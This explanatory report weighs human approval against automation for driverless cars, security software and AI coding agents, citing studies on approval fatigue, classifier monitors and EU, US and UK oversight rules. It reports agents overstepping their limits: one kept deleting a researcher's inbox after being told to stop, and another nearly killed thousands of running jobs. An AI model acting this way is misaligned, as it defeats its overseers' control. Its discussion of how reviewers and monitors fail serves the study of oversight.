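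Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, the agent would have to ask before disabling the account, so the procedure adds an approval. Ghanem's criteria could allow the agent to disable a limited number of accounts a day on its own, if the company has tested a quick way to restore them. Either way, a person would have to approve the deletion. The main drawback of waiting is that the company keeps the data for longer, which may be a problem if the account's owner has asked the company to erase it.

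### Why these methods do less for a moving vehicle

An engineer can restore the previous version of a car's software, but this does not undo a collision. A staged rollout that sends new driving software to 30 cars instead of 3,000 exposes far fewer people to a fault, but it does not make an injury caused by one of those cars any more reversible.

Ghanem says that physical systems need separate treatment because their actions often cannot be reversed. Under Ghanem's rules, software may not take an urgent action that is hard to undo and impossible to check independently in time. Doing nothing in such a case may be tolerable for a company network, but a car that does not brake in an emergency may keep moving towards a pedestrian.

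Designers can instead make such an emergency less likely by controlling the car's speed, its distance from hazards and when it commits to a manoeuvre. Suppose a car takes half a second to detect a hazard and apply the brakes, then slows at 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 10 metres to stop from 20 mph, 20 metres from 30 mph and 32 metres from 40 mph. If a child runs out 15 metres ahead, the car stops in time from 20 mph, but from 30 mph it hits the child at about 18 mph.

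Driving at 20 mph instead of 30 adds about 7.5 seconds to every trip along a 200-metre street, whether or not a child appears. This small delay is easy to justify beside a school, but a similar reduction in speed would achieve much less on an empty motorway.

A car that keeps further away from a row of parked vehicles has more room to steer and more time to respond if a person steps out between them, because it can see the person sooner. This is only possible if the road is wide enough, and moving away may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic.

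The moment of commitment matters most when stopping halfway is dangerous. A car waiting to turn across an oncoming lane can still abandon the turn. Once it has entered the lane, continuing may be safer than stopping. At 10 mph, a car 4.8 metres long needs nearly two seconds to clear a lane 3.5 metres wide. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 25 metres in that time. The driving system therefore has to confirm that the gap is long enough before the car moves.

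Airline pilots work out a similar point before each take-off. Above a certain speed, they continue even if an engine fails, because too little runway is left to stop. A driverless car also needs a different default once it has committed to a turn, and it has to send any question to a remote agent while it is still waiting at the line.

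## When does human approval make a decision safer?

A driverless car can ask a remote agent before it crosses a dark junction, and an AI agent can ask an employee before it deletes an account. Asking makes the decision safer only if the person's answer prevents more harm than the delay and any mistaken refusals cause. Supporters of human approval expect a net benefit because people know things the machine does not, and because their mistakes may differ from the machine's. A pause can also keep one fault from repeating across thousands of machines, and it gives the decision to someone who can be held accountable. These arguments have some force, but in one large experiment most reviewers approved a plainly dangerous command.

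### Context that the machine lacks

Security software may detect a server copying thousands of files at midnight, while the analyst on duty knows that the finance department is moving its records then. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on software that sorts alerts, lists contextual judgement among analysts' contributions. It concludes that the evidence does not yet support leaving critical security decisions to AI alone.

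People also know what they meant by an instruction. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks the riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier let 17 percent of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Someone who tells an agent to clean up a proposed code change may not want it to overwrite the project's shared history, and can say so in seconds if asked.

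But an approval prompt often leaves out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

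*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that sometimes no single request contains the evidence an approver needs. Suppose an agent reads a salary list and an hour later asks to email a spreadsheet to a contractor. Both steps look ordinary, and only someone who remembers the first would think to check the spreadsheet for salaries.

It therefore makes sense to ask the person who set the task for approval, because they know the context, as long as the prompt describes the consequences. Context is a much weaker reason to ask an on-call stranger, who may have less information about the situation than the software has.

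### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

The classic doubt about human checking comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, that automation may "expand rather than eliminate" problems with the human operator. As *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her reasoning, designers automate a job because the machine does it more reliably or cheaply than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. They also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often without adequate support.

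Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They review research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and on how people lose skill when they stop doing a task themselves. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own, as they do with an approval prompt. This is a position paper and does not measure how many harmful actions reviewers miss.

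Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers approved or refused an agent's commands during a coding session. The testers knew the session was an evaluation but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

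Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the decline in care when a person has to approve too many actions. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because about 83 percent of the dangerous commands got through even early on. Automation bias may account for much of the rest, as may indifference, since the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose.

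The same experiment provides rare data on whether people and software make different mistakes. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. At their usual rate, the testers would have refused about 16 of these, but they refused only six. Adding their review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

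Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

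Reviewers performed much better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). People without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. Eleven were necessary for the task, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

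One of the unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved and many would probably have welcomed. Excluding this call, the share blocked rises to 68 percent. But 12 of the 34 approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which the task had not called for.

Yan's study used only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language, and more than a third were for actions that the task did not require. Anthropic's testers read commands and saw one dangerous request in a long run of ordinary ones. Either the wording or the rarity of dangerous requests could explain the gap between the two studies' results, and neither study separates these effects. Company reviewers will usually see harmful requests about as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, so Yan's figures are probably optimistic for companies.

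Another 35 participants in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, but they blocked only 40 percent of unrequested actions overall. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison with the other groups. All the groups reported a similarly strong sense of control, so that feeling is a poor indicator of how much harm a review prevents.

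A high approval rate does not show that people are careless. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97 percent of the requests were harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many of those rejections must concern taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people think harder about a whole plan than about each command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns companies not to treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may only reflect habit or the need to keep working.

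Attackers can exploit human reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### How long a person needs to take over

Even a careful reviewer needs time to understand the situation. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in cars that hand control back to the driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total and nearly all used driving simulators. On average, drivers first braked, steered or pressed a button 2.72 seconds after the alert or hazard appeared.

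Average takeover times in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers respond sooner when a situation is urgent. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in the same experiment, an advantage that a driver in a first real emergency does not have.

The earlier example of a car at 70 mph allowed the driver two seconds to respond. With the measured average response time, the alert has to come about five seconds before the car reaches the obstacle instead of four, or more than six if the driver is holding a phone. The measured times also end at the driver's first action, which may be the wrong one.

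An alert timed for the average driver would leave many people too little time to take control of the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that some drivers take far longer than average. But a very early alert can fail too, because drivers may take it for a false alarm. The review recommends that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin.

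Some cars on the road give the driver far less time than this. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane. That is less than a fifth of the average takeover time.

Security analysts usually have minutes instead of seconds to decide, and the results are more mixed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated the response to 73 attack cases. When a person reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32 cases, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could isolate a user or machine without human approval, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the defence contained only 17 cases because the model had classified other attacks as harmless. Two of its 16 actions a day were mistakes, such as cutting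 off an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Reviewing every alert took 76 human decisions a day, compared with six under automation. The human delays came from a statistical model, so the simulation does not show how well tired analysts would handle that workload.

### Can a pause stop a fault from spreading?

If someone had been required to approve the CrowdStrike update separately for each computer, they would have stopped soon after the first few machines crashed, but nobody can approve 8.5 million installations one by one. People faced with too many requests approve them in bulk, and a fault then spreads as fast as it would have without any approval step. At some point, 62 percent of Claude Code users have either switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that can do almost anything on the computer. One such click also approves later commands that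 the user would have refused.

Staged rollouts and caps on the number of machines affected both interrupt a fault without involving a person. Anthropic says its classifier stopped an agent that was about to end programs across roughly 2,000 groups of running software and delete training jobs in progress. Waiting for a person becomes a hazard when requests arrive faster than people can answer them, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

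Approval is still useful when a change moves from a small test group to the remaining machines. The reviewer then has results from the test group, and refusing that one request protects all the other machines.

### Who takes the blame for a bad approval?

Someone who must explain a decision has a reason to think about it, and anyone harmed by the decision has someone to question. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), based on fieldwork in a security operations centre, notes that an analyst must close each case and is responsible for it even if the AI assistant supplied false information. This responsibility encourages analysts to check the information if they have the time and the original records, but otherwise it only determines in advance who will be blamed.

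Critics call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame while the faulty system stays in use. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines this criticism by sorting human-in-the-loop arrangements according to how much the person can change the result. It borrows the distinctions from computability theory, the mathematics of what a machine can compute with and without answers from an outside source.

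- In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine continue or stop it. A route planner that offers one route to accept or reject works this way.
- In an endpoint action, the machine does its work and the person makes one real choice at the end, such as picking among several routes.
- In an involved interaction, the machine and the person exchange questions and answers throughout, from the destination to the number of stops.

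Most approval prompts are trivial monitoring, in which a person can only let the process continue or halt it. Chiodo and colleagues consider this arrangement especially vulnerable to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage to intervene. They favour more human involvement, but acknowledge that it can make responsibility harder to trace. More frequent exchanges between people and machines help an outsider follow the reasoning, but make it harder to tell whose contribution caused the harm. With a yes-or-no prompt, an investigator can immediately name the person who clicked "yes", although that person had very little influence over the system.

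The same paper groups failures by their source: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the human and outside pressures. Its analysis of the 2018 Uber crash finds problems in every group. The operator's inattention was only one of them, but according to the paper, the law held her liable and not the company.

She had some control, because according to the NTSB an attentive operator could probably have prevented the collision or made it less severe. But paying close attention to the alert would not help a driver who gets half a second's notice before the car leaves its lane.

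A fair test of human approval is whether a competent, attentive person with the same information and time could have prevented the harm. Chiodo and colleagues cite four more precise conditions for effective oversight. The person must understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. A company can check most of these conditions before an accident by testing people on realistic failures. Boeing did not do this in its MCAS simulator trials, which left out the false warnings.

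### Comparing the costs

A simple expected-loss comparison shows when approval is worth having. It pays when

p × c × L > (1 − p) × f × M + D

where

- p is the chance that the proposed action is wrong,
- c is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches,
- L is the loss from a wrong action,
- f is the share of right actions that the reviewer refuses,
- M is the loss from refusing a right action,
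- D is the expected cost of the delay.

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents on an average request. The right side is the loss that the review causes.

In an example with invented figures, security software proposes to isolate a server, and a human reviewer must approve it. There is a 5 percent chance that the server is healthy, in which case isolating it costs $200,000 in lost business. The reviewer catches 70 percent of these mistakes but also refuses 10 percent of the correct isolations, and each such refusal lets an intruder do $50,000 of damage. Waiting for the reviewer costs $1,500 on average. Per proposal, the review prevents an average of $7,000 in losses and causes $6,250, a net saving of $750.

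| Case | Loss prevented | Loss caused | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | $7,000 | $6,250 | Approval |
| Careful reviewer, and quick rollback cuts L to $20,000 | $700 | $6,250 | Automation |
| Reviewer who approves almost everything (c = 0.2, f = 0.02) | $2,000 | $2,450 | Automation |
| Reviewer as good as Yan's participants (c = 0.596, f = 0.059) | $5,960 | $4,303 | Approval |
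| Reviewer as good as Anthropic's testers (c = 0.136, f assumed to be 0.03) | $1,360 | $2,925 | Automation |

The rates in the last two rows come from tasks quite different from the invented server's, so they only illustrate how much depends on the reviewer. A person who approves almost everything rarely blocks an action, but the company still has to wait for the approval.

Rollback affects whether approval is worthwhile more than any other factor in the table. With the careful reviewer, approval saves money only if a needless isolation costs more than about $179,000. If the $1,500 is the cost of a 30-minute wait and rises steadily with time, approval stops saving money after 45 minutes, which a company could easily exceed at night.

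The case for review is also weaker when the software makes fewer mistakes. If 4 percent of the proposed isolations are mistaken, the careful reviewer prevents $5,600 of losses and causes $6,300. At 12.5 percent, the error rate in the simulation with two mistakes in 16 actions, the reviewer prevents $17,500 and causes $5,875.

### What the comparison leaves out

The formula uses average losses, which can hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose one needless isolation in a thousand hits a server that carries hospital alarms and does $100 million of harm. That alone adds $100,000 to the average loss, L. A company that isolates 200 servers a year, 5 percent of them needlessly, makes ten such mistakes a year and should expect the catastrophe about once a century. If it estimates L from last year's incidents, it will almost certainly leave the catastrophe out. Some of the harm would also be deaths, and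 there is no accounting rule for putting a dollar value on those.

The reviewer's catch rate is also an average, and if an automatic check comes first, the relevant rate is the share of the remaining mistakes that the person catches. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of all dangerous commands but only 5 percent of those the classifier had missed. Suppose an automatic check catches 83 percent of mistaken isolations and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of correct ones, as Anthropic's classifier did with coding actions. Fewer than 1 percent of the isolations that pass would then be mistaken. Even if the careful reviewer still caught 70 percent of these mistakes, the review would cause nearly $6,500 of losses per request and prevent only about $1,250.

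The catch rate also depends on how often the reviewer has to answer. Each unnecessary prompt takes a few seconds and makes the reviewer a little less likely to notice the next dangerous one, so a prompt that seems worthwhile on its own may not be worth adding to fifty others.

The calculation can also leave out losses to people who never accepted the risk. If $120,000 of the $200,000 loss falls on customers whom the company will not compensate, the company loses only $80,000. For the company, the careful reviewer then prevents only $2,800 in losses and is not worth the expense, although approval would still be better for everyone taken together. Counting the customers' losses corrects the arithmetic, but a favourable total does not by itself show that the company may expose a patient or a pedestrian to danger.

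The formula covers only the actions a machine proposes. In the simulated attacks, the larger problem was the cases the language model dismissed. Requiring approval before each isolation would not have recovered any of them, because the model would not have requested approval. To find them, people have to review a sample of the dismissed alerts.

### When approval works

Approval works best when the reviewer gets few requests and most of them deserve attention. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. It blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends only the rest to a person. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports a simulated exercise that divided actions in a similar way.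 The AI assistant had to ask before restarting a service, while analysts reversed its unintended blocks afterwards.

Human approval can make a decision safer only if the reviewer has enough time before the decision must be made, even when the reviewer is slow and the request comes at an inconvenient hour. The system must also be able to wait safely. For example, a car stopped at the kerb can stay there, and an agent can leave an account in place until someone approves its deletion.

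The reviewer needs evidence other than the machine's own account. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they cannot mislead it into a bad decision, and found that the classifier did worse when it could read them. A person who sees only the agent's summary could probably be misled in the same way. The approval prompt should state what will change, who will be affected and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends, whether the change can be undone.

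A refusal must stop the action. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Because an agent can ignore an instruction, separate software has to hold the action until the reviewer answers. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse without first consulting a manager.

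Someone has to check that reviewers are still catching mistakes. A company can do this as Anthropic did, by mixing harmless imitations of dangerous requests with real ones and counting how many people refuse them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them enough practice to keep their skills. If the catch rate stays near 14 percent despite these measures, the company should stop counting the approval prompt as a safeguard.

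An organization can let software take reversible actions and put its effort into rollback. If nobody can properly review an irreversible action, the organization can deny the software the power to take it. Claude Code's auto mode takes roughly this approach to sending secrets outside the company. Its classifier never approves the action, so a user who wants it done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

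## What human oversight do laws and regulators require?

Few laws require a person to approve an irreversible action before a machine takes it. Most require only that someone can watch the system and step in, and many do not specify how much time that person must have. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. The requirement does not apply directly to driverless cars and excludes most security software.

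### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults,
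- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the system's output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system,
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The supplier has to provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the duty varies with the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

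Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human confirmation before action only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. For all other high-risk systems, it can be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to intervene.

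The article sets no minimum time to intervene. A regulator could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system that acts faster than a person can respond. The supplier could reply that it has fitted a stop button and that the law requires only proportionate measures. Courts cannot settle this disagreement before the duty applies.

The law is clearer about overseers' authority. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide to the law, Article 26(2) makes the organisation that uses a high-risk system responsible for its overseers' competence, training, authority and support. An employer would therefore have a legal problem if a night technician had to phone a manager before stopping such a system, but might not if the technician had full authority and only two seconds to use it.

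### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk?

One way an AI system can qualify as high-risk under the Act is by having a use listed in Annex III. The list includes AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Commission issued draft guidelines on this classification on 19 May 2026. They are advisory, but in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classifies software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, because a malfunction could cause crashes or block ambulances, but excludes software that only analyses traffic flow.

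Under the draft, a system also counts only if its user is an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. Two cities could run the same traffic-light software and only one would have to meet Article 14. The supplier may not know which one, because critical organisations do not have to disclose their status.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples for power grids that are harder to reconcile. It classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions such as shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. It also excludes a forecasting tool under human supervision, even though the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability.

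In these excluded cases, the human check helps keep the system out of the high-risk class. But Article 14 then does not apply, so the Act does not require anyone to make that check effective.

### Is security software covered?

Under the Annex III guidelines, the critical infrastructure rule does not cover AI that an operator uses solely for cybersecurity, including software that neutralises threats in real time. Hospitals are also not on the list of critical infrastructure, so a tool that isolates a hospital's server would probably fall outside the rule for both reasons.

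The second route to high-risk status is through products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats cybersecurity differently here. A security component can count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property, and a false positive counts as a failure. For example, software that blocks hostile-looking commands in an infusion pump may be high-risk if a false alarm could stop the pump and the pump needs an outside assessment before sale. Purely financial losses do not count, so a shop's lost orders would not bring its security software under the rule.

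The Act also covers only software that infers from its input how to produce an output. It would probably not cover MCAS or CrowdStrike's hand-written patterns, although they caused two of the worst failures described earlier.

The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents", which it defines to include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A fully repaired blackout might not meet that part of the definition, although any death it caused would count separately.

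### Cars and aircraft follow their own laws

The AI Act leaves vehicles largely to existing safety law. Article 14, the Act's human oversight requirement, does not apply directly to cars, trains, ships or unmanned aircraft. When the Commission writes new rules on AI safety components under the laws for these products, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The 2026 amendment extended this arrangement to machinery. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text.

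This instruction has applied since 27 July 2026. It binds the Commission, not carmakers, and the Commission can take a requirement into account without copying it. Carmakers' duties therefore come from vehicle-approval rules. For example, the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles allow a remote operator to help a vehicle but not to drive it.

The amendment also delayed the main duties. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

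A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. If a private operator installs traffic-control software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, Article 14 may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Uber's drivers and the right to a human decision

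Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

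The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber, the company behind the Tempe test car, had breached these limits in its treatment of ride-hailing drivers. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that cooperated on the case. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud, and had deactivated others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. It considered the effects significant because drivers cannot earn money from the platform while their accounts are blocked.

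The deactivations took place between 2018 and 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, so the authority's reading of the law may not be final.

The case shows that a decision can need human involvement even if it is reversible. Uber could reopen a suspended account in moments and pay the driver for lost work, which would make up for the suspension in most cases. But a driver who misses a rent payment in the meantime may suffer harm that back pay does not repair.

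The case also shows how slowly the law can respond. A French human rights group filed the first complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, six years before the fine. Even a driver who asks for a human decision may have to wait, because the GDPR normally gives a company a month to answer. A month is tolerable when the dispute is over a rating, but it is a long time to go without income.

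Article 22 does not specify how much a person must contribute before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture is not enough. The guidelines are not law, but regulators use them. By that standard, Uber's deactivations would still have been solely automated if an employee had routinely approved every one without reviewing it.

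Some of these requirements may change because the Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the amendments as still under negotiation.

### The European supervisor's conditions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, examined what oversight needs to work in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper gives advice and does not interpret the law. It covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as AI, so it applies to systems like MCAS that the AI Act would probably not cover.

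The paper calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, such as preventing harm. It concentrates on oversight in real time, when a person can still act before the decision takes effect. For this to work:

- The operator needs enough time to react and an interface that supports a quick response.
- The system should recognise when it is outside the conditions it was built for, then stop, change its behaviour or call a person.
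- The operator should see how confident the system is and why it reached its decision.
- The operator needs real power to overrule the system, without fear of the consequences if the system later proves right.

It is easy to overlook whether the people overseeing a system have the power to change how it is used. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

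The EDPS also warns that a decision can become automated in practice if the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. It advises organisations to treat a system as if it acted alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The Commission, by contrast, treats the presence of a human operator as a reason for lighter rules on some power-grid tools.

### Driverless cars in America, Britain and UN rules

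The United States mostly regulates driverless cars after something has gone wrong. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve a driving system before it goes on the road. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and it can investigate defects and seek recalls, as it did with Cruise and Waymo. These powers are binding, but they do not ensure that a person can intervene to prevent the first crash.

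When Senator Markey's office questioned the companies in February 2026, no federal standard set a maximum delay, a staffing level or a licence requirement for remote assistance. There was also no federal standard for what a car must do if it lost contact with its remote staff.

States fill some of the gap. California requires permits, and the state took Cruise's driverless cars off the road. From July 2026, a 2024 California law requires driverless cars to have a voice link that emergency crews can use to reach a remote human operator. If officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. The rule addresses delays like Waymo's in the San Francisco blackout, but a car stuck in a junction may be unable to follow the instruction.

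Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be approved in advance. To qualify, a vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot win approval by promising that an attentive person will catch the system's mistakes, which is the safeguard Uber relied on in Tempe.

If a car sometimes needs a person on board to take over, the Act requires a transition period long enough for that person to take control. The car must keep driving safely during that period and respond safely if the person does not take over. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The Act leaves details, such as staffing and what happens after a lost connection, to later regulations and the conditions of each approval. In June 2025 the government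 said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, binds the countries that apply it and covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver sits ready to take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must keep control and normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins an automatic stop, though a severe fault can justify an earlier one. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Drivers in the simulator studies took, on average, a fraction of that time.

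Regulation 157 sets no duties for remote staff because it relies on a driver in the seat. But if that driver falls asleep, the car must stop itself, much as a driverless car would after losing contact.

### Advice for industrial control systems

The computers that run power stations, water plants and factories are called operational technology. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, to make sure a plant can continue safely if its AI fails, and not to let large language models make safety decisions in these systems.

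This advice is not binding, but it covers a gap in the AI Act because it applies even if a country has not designated the plant as critical or the AI has no formal safety function.

### Where time and authority are missing

| Rule | Status | Time to intervene | Authority to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not specified | Required |
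| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Normally a month to answer a request | Only in guidelines |
| EDPS paper | Advice | Enough to react | Real power to overrule |
| UK Act, for a person on board | Binding once in operation | Long enough to take control | Control of the car |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding where countries apply it | Normally at least ten seconds | Control of the car |
| Guidance on operational technology | Advice | No fixed figure | People keep responsibility for safety |

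The UN rule can set a specific time because it covers one task, taking over a car in its lane. The AI Act covers uses ranging from traffic lights to exam grading, and no single time would suit them all. The Act could still have required each supplier to measure how long a competent person needs to intervene and to show that the system allows that much time. Without such a requirement, a company can document a trained overseer, a clear display and a stop button even if the system finishes acting before anyone can press the button.
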